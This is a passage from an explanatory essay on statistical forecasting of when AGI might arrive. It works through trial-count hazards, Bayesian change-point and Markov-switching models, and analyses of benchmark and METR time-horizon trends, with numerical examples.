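Even the modest speed-up raises the forecast above 9.2%, the maximum for any start time, because extra trials can push the yearly hazard above its initial value. At w = 3.3 and γ = 100, the hazard for 2027 is about 1.6%, compared with 1% in 1957.

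The gain is limited because w multiplies the 15 recent years of failure as well as the ten years to come. For any α, the gamma formula gives the chance of no AGI as

((b + 55 + 15w)/(b + 55 + 25w))^α.

As w grows, the fixed terms b and 55 become negligible, and the fraction approaches 15/25. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 therefore cannot exceed 1 − (15/25)^α, which is 40% for α = 1 and 23% for α = 0.5. This limit doesn't depend on the first-trial probability or the slow era, so for α = 1 it equals the 40% that the time-invariant rule gave for the fast era alone.

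This ceiling assumes that the next ten years are like the last fifteen. If the fast era began in 2020 instead of 2012, there are only seven fast years of failure and the ceiling rises to 10/17, or 59%. But at w = 3.3 and γ = 100 the forecast only rises from 14% to 15%, so the date of the break matters much more to someone who thinks the speed-up was enormous. Doubling the rate from 3.3 to 6.6 trials a year in 2027 has a larger effect, raising the forecast to 24%. To go above the ceiling, a forecaster needs a reason to expect the coming decade to be faster than the recent past, or evidence about AI systems that a count of failures leaves out.

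### If fast growth ends around 2030

AI progress may also slow in the coming years. According to 80,000 Hours, the AI industry has grown so quickly partly by taking chips, electricity and technical staff from the rest of the economy. If its inputs keep growing at current rates, by 2032 it will be using a huge share of all three, leaving little more to take. Investors may also hesitate to pay for a trillion-dollar training run unless AI has by then shown that it can replace human labour on a large scale. Progress would continue as manufacturers built more factories and better chips, but as "a bit of a slower grind". The article therefore calls 2028 to 2032 a possible make-or-break period for AGI.

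In the running example, suppose that the fast rate of 3.3 trials a year lasts through 2030 and then drops back to one trial a year. The next ten years then contain 4 × 3.3 + 6 = 19.2 trials instead of 33, and with γ = 100 the forecast falls from 14% to about 9%. The first four years account for 6.1 percentage points of the 9%. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030, the yearly hazard drops from about 1.5% to less than 0.5%, mostly because there are fewer trials each year and only slightly because of the extra failures. The chance of arrival in the ten years from 2031 would then be 4.4%, compared with 13% if fast growth had continued. The end date of fast growth is fixed here for simplicity, but a Markov-switching model would treat it as random.

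On these numbers, "make-or-break" describes how the probability is spread over time. It does not mean that AGI is likely by 2032, since the chance of AGI in the four fast years is only 12%, even with ten trials a year.

Davidson's own long-range forecast includes a slowdown of this kind. It assumes that growth in the number of AI researchers falls from 11% to about 4% a year after 2036, and that spending on the largest training run stops rising. The central estimate of the probability of arrival is 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, which implies an average hazard of about 0.5% a year before 2036 and 0.2% afterwards.

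If the number of researchers stops growing, the count of trials nearly stops rising too, because each year adds a smaller percentage to the total. In one calculation, Davidson let the field grow at 4.3% a year until 2100 and then held it constant. This gave a 60% chance that AGI would take more than 300 years and a 41% chance that it would take more than 1.2 million. Few people who expect slower progress after 2030 would accept that a million years of steady research adds so little. 80,000 Hours, for example, thinks AGI would almost certainly still come eventually. The percentage rule seems safer for a slowdown of a decade or two than for a permanent plateau.

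The case for a slowdown also depends on which inputs are counted. A chip shortage limits raw compute, but better algorithms let developers do more with the chips they have. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning. OpenAI spent about $4,500 per question on it in late 2024 and matched the result a year later for $11 per question. The article also says that AI companies have so far found something new to scale whenever an old method began to give diminishing returns. They moved from predicting text to training on human feedback, and then to training models to reason and giving them longer to think. If AI systems took over AI research, progress might speed up just as chips and staff became scarcer.

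However, the article notes that software engineering is only part of AI research and that improvements become harder to find, so companies may need more and more help from AI just to keep up their present pace. A forecaster who accepts the shortage of chips but expects algorithms to keep improving should use a rate between 1 and 3.3 trials a year after 2030, which gives a forecast between 9% and 14% in the running example.

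## Finding a change-point and forecasting beyond it

The calculations so far assumed the 2012 boundary and the size of the speed-up. A change-point model estimates both from a progress indicator, such as a series of benchmark scores. The forecaster must still convert the estimated pace into a chance of arrival.

### One break at an unknown date

Suppose a series of T observations follows one rule up to observation k and another rule afterwards, and the forecaster knows neither k nor the parameters of either rule. For each possible k, split the series there and work out how probable each piece was, averaging over the prior for its parameters. This average is the marginal likelihood of the piece, written m. Bayes' theorem then gives

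P(break after k | data) ∝ P(k) × m(first k observations) × m(remaining T − k observations).

Suppose a researcher notes each year whether the best score on some benchmark rose by more than a set amount. Over seven years the answers are no, no, no, no, yes, yes, yes. Within an era, every year has the same unknown chance of a yes, and that chance has Laplace's flat prior. A particular sequence of n years containing s yeses then has probability s!(n − s)!/(n + 1)!.

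Without a break, the probability of this series is 4! × 3!/8!, or 1/280. With a break after the fourth year, it is 1/5 × 1/4, or 1/20. Given a break, and if all six possible dates were equally likely beforehand, the probability that it came after the fourth year is 57%, compared with 14% for the third and 13% for the fifth. The series' average probability over the six dates is 7/480, which is 4.1 times its probability without a break.

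That Bayes factor is modest, even though the pattern is about as clear as it could be. Longer series can provide decisive evidence. *Prior Elicitation in Multiple Change-Point Models* (Koop and Potter, 2004) reanalysed a standard test case, the yearly number of serious British coal-mining disasters over 112 years from 1851. Disasters became much rarer around 1890, and the paper's figures imply a Bayes factor of about six trillion in favor of a break.

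### Several breaks in order

A series with several breaks is harder to analyse because the number of possible combinations of break dates grows very quickly. Five breaks in a hundred observations can be placed in more than 71 million ways. Chib (1998), in *Estimation and comparison of multiple change-point models*, avoided searching through these combinations by giving each observation a hidden state, the number of the era it belongs to. From era i, the state either stays the same, with probability p_i, or advances to era i + 1. It cannot skip an era or return to an earlier one, although the Markov-switching models of the next section allow returns.

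The computer starts with a guess at the parameters of each era. It works forward through the series, calculating the probability of each era at each date from the data up to that date. It then works backward, drawing one complete sequence of eras. Given that sequence, it draws new parameters for each era and repeats the process with them. After thousands of rounds, the share of sequences with a break at a given date estimates the probability of a break there. To choose the number of breaks, the analyst fits a separate model for each number and compares their marginal likelihoods.

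When the number of breaks is fixed, the prior has to force them all to happen before the data end, because a constant chance of moving to the next regime doesn't guarantee that they will. Koop and Potter calculated that, for the coal-mining data with Chib's settings, the model with one break puts 76% of the prior probability on the last possible date.

The evidence for the break around 1890 was strong enough to override this, but in the model with two breaks, the probability distribution for the date of the second still had a large spike at the end of the series. The choice of prior also changed the forecasts. The chance of two or more disasters in the following year was above a third with Chib's prior and about a fifth with uniform priors. An AI forecaster should be wary of this effect, since a false break at the end of the data looks just like the start of a new era.

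### Tracking the time since the last break

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, developed a method that updates with each new observation. It tracks the run length, the number of observations since the last break, and keeps a probability for every possible value. It also needs an exit probability, the chance at each step that the present era ends. When an observation arrives, the algorithm does the following:

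1. For each run length, it uses only the data in that run to calculate how probable the new observation was.
2. It multiplies the weight on each run length by that probability.
3. It moves most of each weight to a run one step longer. The remainder, a share equal to the exit probability, goes to run length zero, which means that a new era starts with the next observation.
4. It rescales the weights so that they sum to one.

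This example uses the same seven years, with an exit probability of 10%. After four noes, the weight is 0.74 on a run of four and 0.10 on a run of zero, with the rest in between. The fifth year is a yes. Laplace's rule gives that a chance of 1/6 after a run of four, and 1/2 after a run of zero, which means a new era. Multiplying each weight by its chance gives 0.123 and 0.050, and the other run lengths add 0.042, for a total of 0.216. The new era's share is therefore 0.050/0.216, or 23%. Because of the 10% exit probability, a tenth of that moves back to run length zero, which leaves 21%.

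| After year | Answer | No break so far | Present era began in year 5 | Chance of a yes next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | no | 74% | 10% | 22% |
| 5 | yes | 51% | 21% | 41% |
| 6 | yes | 32% | 30% | 56% |
| 7 | yes | 19% | 37% | 66% |

The final 66% lies between the 44% that Laplace's rule gives for all seven years and the 80% it gives for only the last three. The recent years count for more, but the earlier ones still count, and they count more the likelier it is that there was no break.

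Adams and MacKay tried the algorithm on 4,050 magnetic measurements taken while drilling a well, three years of daily stock returns, and the coal-mining disasters. In the well data, the estimated run length dropped to zero where the readings jumped, and the forecasts were then less certain until some data from the new era had arrived. Series on frontier AI systems often have only a few dozen points, so the exit probability chosen in advance matters much more.

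### Allowing for the next break

Chib's model assumes that the last regime never ends. This is harmless when describing the past, but anyone who has found several breaks in a series should expect more breaks in the future.

Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, extended the model so that new eras can begin after the data end. They treat the parameters of all eras as draws from one common distribution and estimate its centre and spread from the past eras, which is a form of the pooling covered later. If those eras were alike, the next one will probably resemble them. They forecast by simulating many futures. For each month of each future, they draw at random whether the current era ends, and if it does, they draw the new era's parameters from the common distribution.

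They tested this on the interest rate of three-month US Treasury bills. The monthly data from 1947 to 1997 supported six breaks, and they forecast the following 60 months. Their model's typical error was 1.36 percentage points, compared with 2.06 for a model fitted to the whole history without breaks, 2.00 for one fitted to the latest five years, and 2.04 for one that gradually discounted old data.

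The advantage was clearest in 2001 and 2002, after rates had fallen sharply. The actual rate landed in the extreme tails of the forecast about two-thirds of the time when the model allowed no new breaks, and never when the model allowed them. However, all 60 forecasts start from December 1997, so they amount to a single trial, in which a break happened to occur.

Koop and Potter, in *Forecasting and Estimating Multiple Change-Point Models* (2004; later version published as *Estimation and Forecasting in Models with Multiple Breaks*, 2007), removed the need to fix the number of breaks. Their model allows as many eras as there are observations, but any of them can begin after the data end, so the number within the data is not fixed. The model uses the lengths of past eras to estimate how long the next will last.

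They also disagree with Pesaran and colleagues about what follows a break, and model the parameters as a random walk from one era to the next. They argue that the most recent eras of a time series should have the most influence on the next one, whereas a common distribution gives an era from decades ago as much influence as the latest.

This matters for AI because the latest era is usually the fastest. With γ = 100 and 3.3 trials per fast year, the running example gave a 14% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Suppose that each year from 2027 has a 10% chance of starting a new era, with at most one new era by 2036. If the new rate is the average of the slow and fast rates, 2.15 trials a year, the forecast falls to 12%. If the new rate is equally likely to be somewhat above or below 3.3, the forecast stays at about 14%. The gap between these two forecasts would widen over a longer horizon because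 a new era would be more likely to start.

### A reported acceleration in benchmark scores

Most AI benchmarks are useful for only a few years before the best systems reach the top of the scale, so no single one gives a long series. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 of them together using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They assume that model m's score on benchmark b is

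σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty, α_b how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. Because many models took several of the same tests, the fit can place all the models and benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI uses this method, with a different scaling, for its regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index.

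On this scale the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, slightly less than the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines with one break, and the best-fitting break was in April 2024. The slope was 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 after, or 1.95 times as steep. This fell just short of the twofold increase they had set as the threshold for declaring an acceleration.

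They also tested the procedure on simulated data. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months. But in simulations with no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, and 54% in the worst case. Even if it never missed a real acceleration, a positive result would multiply the odds of an acceleration by only 1/0.38, or 2.6, which would raise a forecaster's probability from 50% to 72%.

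In the running example, suppose the number of trials a year rises in proportion to the slope of this index. A 1.95-fold speed-up from the start of 2024 then raises the rate from 3.3 to 6.4 trials a year, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2036 from 14% to 23%. Weighting the forecasts without and with the speed-up by 28% and 72% gives 21%. That is still a large increase for such uncertain evidence, and it assumes that benchmark points translate directly into chances of AGI.

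Ho and colleagues also made a hindcast, a forecast that uses only the data available at a past date. A straight line fitted at the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They chose that date to be as unfavorable as possible, just before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, a type that works through a problem step by step before answering. In the later fit, the fast era began about five months before that date.

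Their forecast for October 2028, still two years away, is about 4.4 units, up from 2.65 for GPT-5. It uses the average slope of 0.55 units a year, although their own two-line fit suggests that this slope describes neither the older period nor the recent one. Over three years, the average slope adds 1.65 units, whereas the recent slope would add 2.1 and the older one 1.1.

### METR's time horizons and the predicted plateau

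METR, a research non-profit, measures AI systems by their time horizon. A system's time horizon is how long human professionals take to do the software tasks that it completes with a 50% success rate. METR originally found that the horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and predicted that within five years AI would automate many software tasks that take people a month.

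METR's researchers also noted that the doubling time may have shortened to about four months in 2024. Under Ho and colleagues' conversion between their scale and time horizons, the April 2024 break corresponds to a fall in doubling time from 6.4 to 3.3 months. The two findings support each other less than they seem to, because both come from largely the same AI systems.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani proposed a different reading in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026). They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading systems. Such a curve rises almost exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling. Its growth is fastest at the inflection point, which they dated to 6 June 2025.

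Later data contradict that curve. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its inflection point, here June 2025, so the horizon could never exceed twice its level in that month. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months, it would pass that limit in January 2026. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR's plot still showed exponential growth when it ended in May 2026 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos.

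Yet the logistic curve had fitted the earlier data best, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340 for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues warned that this comparison was unfair because they had chosen their curve to minimise errors in the horizon, while METR had minimised errors in the horizon's logarithm, which gives the longest horizons much less influence.

The main model from Ge and colleagues multiplies a logistic curve for the basic abilities of language models by a term that grows with a second logistic curve, for reasoning. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for basic abilities and June 2026 for reasoning. Ge and colleagues also proved that a product of such curves can look exponential as long as new curves keep starting to rise, and that it levels off after the last one.

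Ge and colleagues' forecast departs from METR's only after about July 2026, two months after METR's series ended, so the series cannot be used to choose between them. Like Chib's model, the two-part model does not allow a new era after the last one. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that only someone who knows the field can judge whether another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning is coming. A forecaster could instead give such a breakthrough a yearly probability, as Pesaran and colleagues did for interest rates.

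### A proposed test for "jolts"

Some forecasters expect growth to become faster than exponential, with ever shorter doubling times. In *Jolting Technologies*, Orban (2025) proposed detecting this by looking for a "jolt", a sustained positive third derivative of a capability measure, which means that its acceleration keeps increasing.

A positive third derivative does not guarantee that doubling times are getting shorter, as Orban acknowledges. If C = e^(kt), with k positive and constant, the third derivative is k³e^(kt), which is always positive even though the doubling time never changes. A logistic curve also has a positive third derivative below 21% of its ceiling and again above 79%, as it levels off. A more direct test is whether the growth rate C′/C is rising, or equivalently whether the logarithm of C curves upwards.

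Orban tested, on simulated data, a detector that combines several features of the curve. It found 95% of the jolts at low noise and 85% at high noise, with false alarms in 5% and 15% of cases respectively. Orban has not applied the detector to a real series because suitable data over a long enough period do not exist, so there is no forecast to check. Real data would be a hard test because estimating a third derivative greatly magnifies noise.

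### When the measurement changes the trend

A change-point model treats its indicator as observed data, but a time horizon is itself an estimate from a statistical model. METR's method assumes that the log-odds of success fall linearly with the logarithm of the time humans need for a task. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian replaced that line with a flexible curve and refitted the model to METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

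They found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Outside this range, difficulty rises roughly in line with the logarithm of the time people take. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's plot.

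On all 12 measures, the new curves predicted success on unseen groups of tasks better than the straight line did. The estimates changed most for GPT-4-era systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some moved outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals.

This could easily mislead a change-point model. Even if capability rises steadily, the refitted horizon will grow faster as systems cross the flat stretch and then slow again. The model could fit a short period of fast growth that came entirely from the choice of tasks.

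Nguyen and Fithian's method can be used to check for this problem, though they did not test for breaks themselves. It also estimates each system's ability directly, without converting it into human time, so a break that appears in the horizons but not in the abilities probably comes from the conversion. After rescaling, the abilities match METR's published trend almost exactly, so the steady long-run rise does not depend on the flat stretch.

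They also warn that the relationship could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the longest in the present set. Benchmark indices have similar problems. Ho and colleagues note that their capability estimates depend on which benchmarks they include, and that outside testers often use different software and settings for different models. A change in how developers run the tests could look like a change in progress.

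### Smooth acceleration mistaken for a break

Fitting a model that allows only one break gives a best-fitting date for it even when the pace changed gradually. Suppose a capability score rises with the square of time, so that its slope increases steadily from zero. The best fit with two straight lines puts the break halfway through the series, with the second line three times as steep as the first. The slope did not change abruptly at that date, and a longer series would move the break.

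Koop and Potter found something similar in US economic data from 1947 to 2004. Earlier research had concluded that economic growth suddenly became less volatile around 1984, and a model with one break gave the same result. When they let the number of breaks vary, they found about 40 eras, and volatility declined much more gradually. For inflation, the one-break model placed the break near the start of the data and did not capture the upheaval of the 1970s and early 1980s.

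The distinction affects forecasts even when both models show that progress has sped up. In the squared-time example, the second line has a slope 1.5 times the average for the whole series, but by the end the true slope is twice the average and still rising. Extending the line will therefore underestimate future progress. If the pace instead jumped once and then held steady, extending the curve will overestimate it.

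## Estimating how long a fast era will last with Markov-switching models

A change-point model can estimate when the present era began, but an arrival forecast also depends on when it will end. In Chib's one-way chain, an era that has ended never comes back. A Markov-switching model lets a series move back and forth between a few kinds of era, so each completed era is evidence about how long the next one of the same kind will last. Economists have used these models for decades to study recessions, and their results suggest roughly how much data such an estimate needs.

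### Hamilton's model of expansions and recessions

Hamilton (1989), in *A New Approach to the Economic Analysis of Nonstationary Time Series*, modelled the quarterly growth of US real gross national product (GNP). In each quarter the economy is in one of two states, and nobody observes the state directly. Growth is the average for that state plus random noise:

y_t = μ(s_t) + ε_t,

where s_t is the state in quarter t and μ(s_t) is its average growth rate. In Hamilton's full version, growth also depends on how far each of the previous four quarters was from the average for its own state.

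A transition matrix gives the chance of moving from each state to the other. Boldin (1996), in *A Check on the Robustness of Hamilton's Markov Switching Model Approach*, quotes Hamilton's estimates for 1952 to 1984. Output grew by 1.16% a quarter in one state and shrank by 0.36% a quarter in the other, and the transition probabilities were:

| State this quarter | Expansion next quarter | Recession next quarter |
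|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Recession | 24.5% | 75.5% |

In a Markov model, the next state depends only on the present one, so an expansion that has lasted five years is as likely to end next quarter as one that has just begun.

The mean length of a state follows from its staying probability, p. A visit always lasts at least one quarter. It lasts at least two with probability p, at least three with probability p², and so on. Adding up these probabilities gives the mean:

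1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p).

A regime's mean duration is 1/(1 − p), where 1 − p is the probability of leaving it in each period. With Hamilton's estimates, an expansion lasts 1/0.0951, or 10.5 quarters, on average, and a recession lasts 1/0.245, or 4.1 quarters. A fast era of AI research with a 6% chance of ending each year would last 16.7 years on average.

### Inferring the state from the data

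Hamilton's filter estimates the probability of each state from growth up to the present. Each quarter it does the following:

1. It uses the transition matrix to turn last quarter's state probabilities into a prediction for this quarter.
2. It calculates how probable this quarter's growth would be in each state.
3. It multiplies the predicted probability of each state by that number and rescales, as in Bayes' theorem.

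*Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (Hamilton, 2016) gives estimates for a simpler version without the four earlier quarters, fitted to US gross domestic product from 1947 to 2004. Growth averages 4.62% a year in expansions and −0.48% in recessions, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3.34 points. The probability of staying in the same state from one quarter to the next is 0.92 for expansions and 0.74 for recessions. If the probability of a recession was 10% last quarter, the transition matrix raises it to 14.6% this quarter. If output shrinks at an annual rate of 2%, which is about 6.4 times as probable in a recession as in an expansion, the probability of a recession rises to 52%. A second quarter like that raises it to 83%.

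The analyst can also use the filter to estimate the growth rates and transition probabilities. Step 2 gives the probability of each quarter's growth, averaged over the two states, and multiplying these probabilities together gives the likelihood of the whole series. The analyst then searches for the parameters that maximize this likelihood.

In a Bayesian version, the computer alternates between drawing states and parameters, as in Chib's method. The usual prior for an exit probability is a beta distribution, which the computer updates by counting exits and non-exits in the sampled sequence of states. Suppose the prior is Beta(1, 9), and one sampled sequence contains 100 quarters of expansion, seven of them followed by a recession. The distribution given that sequence is then Beta(8, 102), with a mean of 7.3%. The estimate depends heavily on those seven exits. If none of the 100 quarters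 had been followed by a recession, the distribution would be Beta(1, 109), with a mean below 1%.

### How well the US data determine the length of an expansion

Hamilton's sample contains seven recessions, but the estimated durations are still uncertain. *Markov switching autoregression models*, a statsmodels software guide that repeats his analysis, gives a 95% interval of 2.2% to 17% for the chance that an expansion ends in a given quarter. That corresponds to a mean expansion of 6 to 45 quarters.

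Rarer switches leave even more uncertainty. The manual for Stata's *mswitch*, a similar program, fits two states to the US federal funds rate, the rate at which banks lend to each other overnight, from 1954 to 2010. The estimated chance of staying in the low-rate state is 98.2% a quarter, which implies a mean length of 14 years. Even with 226 quarters of data, the 95% interval for that mean runs from about 5 to 44 years.

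The estimates also depend on the version of the data. Boldin refitted Hamilton's model to revised GNP figures for the same years and found three peaks in the likelihood. The one that matched Hamilton's estimates was the lowest. With the sample extended to 1994, that peak disappeared. In the best fit, recessions averaged 1.3 quarters, and expansions averaged 32 quarters, three times as long as before. Lam (1997), in *A Markov Switching Model of GNP Growth With Duration Dependence*, also found very short recessions. The probability of staying in recession from one quarter to the next was 0.21 instead of 0.76, and Lam traced the change to the revisions rather than the extra years.

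Part of the problem seems to be fitting Hamilton's particular specification to noisy data. The simpler version fitted to 1947–2004 gives mean lengths of 12.5 quarters for expansions and 3.8 for recessions, close to the original estimates. Boldin got more stable results with three states for recession, rapid growth and normal expansion.

It is also hard to test whether there are two states at all. If there is only one, the exit probability has no effect on the data, so even a large sample can't determine its value, and the usual likelihood-ratio test is invalid. Anyone fitting a fast and a slow state to an AI capability index would face the same problem with a much shorter series.

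### One unfinished era

Economists can count completed expansions. Yardeni Research (2019) lists 33 in the United States between 1854 and 2007, including 11 after 1945 with an average length of 58 months. In the running example, the fast era of AI research began in 2012 and has lasted 15 years without an exit.

Let e be the yearly exit probability, and start with a uniform prior. The chance that the era survives 15 years is (1 − e)^15, so this is the shape of the posterior. Averaging the chance of m more years, (1 − e)^m, over it gives

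chance that the era lasts at least m more years = 16/(16 + m).

The median is therefore 16 more years. The mean is infinite, because the sum 16/17 + 16/18 + 16/19 and so on grows without limit. This happens because the posterior puts enough weight on exit probabilities very close to zero, where eras last for thousands of years. A forecaster should use the median, or the chance that the era lasts until a given date.

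This is Laplace's rule again, applied to the end of the era instead of the arrival of the technology, and it has the same fault. A uniform prior gives any new era a 50% chance of ending in its first year. A Beta(1, 9) prior lowers that to 10%. If the era has lasted 15 years, that prior updates to Beta(1, 24), and the chance that the era lasts at least m more years is 24/(24 + m), so the median time remaining is 24 years. A Beta(1, 99) prior, which gives a 1% chance of ending in the first year, leads to a median of 114 years after the same 15 years.

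The estimate of how long a fast era will last depends mainly on the prior because, as with the hazard of AGI, an unbroken record is good evidence only against a high yearly chance of the era ending. Fifteen years without a switch hardly distinguish an era that will last about a century from one that will last about a millennium.

The spread of the prior matters as well as its mean. Beta(2, 18) has the same 10% mean as Beta(1, 9) but gives less weight to values near zero. After a fast era has lasted 15 years, Beta(2, 18) gives a median remaining duration of 14 years instead of 24, and a mean of 33 years instead of infinity.

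All these figures also depend on when the era began. Ho and colleagues' best-fitting break in benchmark scores was in April 2024. If the present era began in 2024, it has lasted only three years, and the uniform prior gives a median of four more. In that case the era that began in 2012 has already ended and a faster one has followed it, so the end of a fast era does not always bring a slowdown.

### From durations to an arrival forecast

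No published AGI forecast appears to use a Markov-switching model. Current timeline models mostly account for changes in the pace of progress by modelling their causes. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes a line of work that began with estimates of the human brain's computing power. Later models added algorithmic progress, and then the speed-up from automating AI research. The calculation below is a proposed way to add random changes of era to an outside-view forecast.

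Suppose that AI research is in the fast state at the start of 2027. The yearly hazard is 3% in the fast state and 0.3% in the slow one. At the end of each fast year without AGI, there is a 6% chance of moving to the slow state for good, close to the 5.9% posterior mean under the uniform prior. Each fast year therefore has three possible outcomes:

- AGI arrives, with probability 3%.
- AGI does not arrive and the era ends, with probability 0.97 × 0.06, or 5.8%.
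- AGI does not arrive and the era continues, with probability 0.97 × 0.94, or 91.2%.

After the first year, there is a 91.2% chance of being in the fast state without AGI and a 5.8% chance of being in the slow state without it. Repeating the calculation, with a 0.3% hazard for the part that has moved to the slow state, gives these chances of arrival:

| Years from start of 2027 | Fast era never ends | 6% yearly chance of ending | Slow state throughout |
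|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 21% | 3% |
| 20 | 46% | 31% | 6% |
| 50 | 78% | 41% | 14% |

The possibility of an exit from the fast era lowers the ten-year forecast by 5 percentage points and the twenty-year forecast by 15, to 31%. Only 2 of those 31 points come from the slow state. Even with no time limit, the chance that AGI arrives before the fast era ends is only 0.03/(0.03 + 0.97 × 0.06), or 34%.

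The hazard a forecaster should assign to future years also falls, although the hazard within each state is constant. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2036, there is only about an even chance that the fast era is still running, so the forecast hazard for 2037 is 1.7%, down from 3% in 2027.

The 3% and 0.3% are assumptions, and the running example had a lower hazard. With γ at 100 and each fast year counted as 3.3 trials, that example gave a 14% chance of AGI by the end of 2036 if the fast era continued. Adding a 6% yearly chance of dropping to one trial a year lowers that forecast to 12% and the twenty-year forecast from 24% to 18%.

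In practice the exit probability is uncertain too. Averaging over the posteriors from the previous section, instead of fixing the exit probability at 6%, gives:

| Prior on the exit probability | Median further length of fast era | AGI within 10 years | AGI within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 16 years | 22% | 33% |
| Beta(2, 18) | 14 years | 22% | 32% |
| Beta(1, 9) | 24 years | 23% | 36% |
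| Beta(1, 99) | 114 years | 25% | 43% |

The choice of prior can change the median length of the fast era eightfold, but it changes the ten-year forecast by only three percentage points, because even a forecaster with a uniform prior expects the era to last for most of those ten years. The assumed 3% hazard matters far more to that forecast, since halving the hazard to 1.5% would roughly halve the forecast.

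Forecasters are also uncertain which state progress is in now, and the filter would help them estimate this. They could apply it to a progress indicator each year and weight the two forecasts by the resulting probabilities. If the filter gave an 80% chance that AI was still in the fast state, the ten-year forecast would be 0.8 × 21% + 0.2 × 3%, or about 17%. The indicator can help identify only the current state, so forecasters still have to choose the hazard for each state.

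The assumption about what follows the fast era affects the forecast more than the possibility of a later revival. If the slow state has a 5% yearly chance of giving way to another fast era, the twenty-year forecast rises only from 31% to 34%. If instead half of all exits from the fast era lead to a still faster one with a hazard of 6% a year, as someone might believe after the 2024 acceleration, the forecast is 44%, almost as high as if the fast era never ended.

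### Exit probabilities that change with age

An era may become more or less likely to end as it ages, so a constant exit probability is a convenient simplification. If 80,000 Hours is right about the limits on chips, electricity and staff, the present era will become harder to sustain around 2030. But a long boom also builds up institutions, customers and trained people that might help it continue.

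*Duration Dependent Transitions in a Markov Model of U.S. GNP Growth* (Durland and McCurdy, 1993) extended Hamilton's filter so that the transition probabilities depend on how long the present state has lasted. The filter must then track both the state and its age, much as Adams and MacKay's algorithm tracks run length. Lam's version makes the probability of staying in a state an S-shaped function of its age and treats every age above forty quarters as forty, which keeps the number of combinations manageable.

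Hidden semi-Markov models are more general because they draw the length of each stay in a state from a distribution that can have any shape. A constant exit probability is the special case in which that distribution is geometric, so the probability of a given length falls by the same factor with each extra year. A forecaster who thinks eras rarely end in their first five years and rarely last beyond thirty can choose a distribution that gives those lengths little probability.

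Even with many business cycles to study, economists disagree about whether expansions and recessions become more likely to end as they age. Durland and McCurdy found that recessions do, but found no such effect for expansions. Lam found that expansions become less likely to end. In one version of the model, the probability that an expansion would continue for another quarter was about 0.80 at its start, 0.90 after ten quarters and 0.95 after 20. *Duration Dependence in US Expansions* reports that expansions become more likely to end, with the chance of a recession within the next year rising from about 10% after five quarters to 30–40% after more than 35.

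Lam's pattern could arise even if age does not protect an expansion. If some expansions are fragile and others robust, the fragile ones end early and the survivors are mostly robust, so the average exit rate falls with age even if each expansion's own rate is constant. The uniform prior for the AI era produces a similar fall, from 50% to 5.9%, only because the forecaster has learned that the era was not fragile.

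Lam also found that growth slows as an expansion ages. In a version of the model with constant transition probabilities, growth fell from 1.57% a quarter at the start of an expansion to 0.47% after eight years, only slightly different from the rate at the start of a contraction. A fast era of AI research might likewise fade gradually instead of ending on a particular date, and a two-state model with a fixed hazard in each state could not capture this.

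For AGI forecasts of a decade or two, age dependence may not matter much. Suppose the exit probability is 2% at the end of 2027 and rises by one percentage point every year. The chance that the fast era is still running in 2046 is then 11%, compared with 31% if the exit probability is always 6%. But the chance of AGI is similar in both cases. It is 22% within ten years and 30% within twenty when the exit probability rises, compared with 21% and 31% when it is constant. The rising exit probability makes the era less likely to end in the early years and more likely to end in the later ones, and these two effects on the chance of AGI nearly cancel.

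The exit probability can also depend on something observable. statsmodels reproduces a 1994 model by Andrew Filardo in which the chance of leaving normal growth depends on an index of leading economic indicators. That chance is 1.3% a month when the index grows at its average rate and 7% when it grows one percentage point slower. An AI version could use orders for chips or spending on new data centers, which would let the forecast respond to early signs of a slowdown. But Filardo's estimates used 514 months of data that included several recessions. With no exits in the present AI era, a forecaster would have to guess how strongly the exit probability responds to the indicator.

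### Earlier AI booms as completed spells

Earlier periods of optimism and heavy funding in AI research ended. If their exit probability was similar to the present era's, they provide the observed exits that the present era lacks. A boom that ended after L years adds one exit and L − 1 years of survival to the count.

Suppose, for illustration, that there were two earlier booms and each lasted eight years. Together they add two exits and 14 years of survival. The results are:

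| Prior on the exit probability | Median further length, present era only | With two earlier booms |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 16 years | 8 years |
| Beta(1, 9) | 24 years | 10 years |

Two completed spells more than halve the forecast length and bring the forecasters' estimates much closer together. They also make the mean finite, at 15 years for the uniform prior and 19 for Beta(1, 9). With the uniform prior and the hazards used above, the chance of AGI within twenty years falls from 33% to 27%.

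It is hard to tell whether the earlier booms were eras of the same kind as the present one. They were mainly cycles of funding and expectations, and funding can collapse while technical progress continues, or recover without any new ideas. The present boom is also much larger and earns revenue from a wide range of customers, which may make it more durable, but it depends on very large investments, which could make it more fragile. A forecaster who doubts the comparison can give the earlier booms less weight. At half weight, they add one exit and seven years of survival, and the median remaining duration under the uniform prior is about ten years.

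## Discounting old evidence without discarding it

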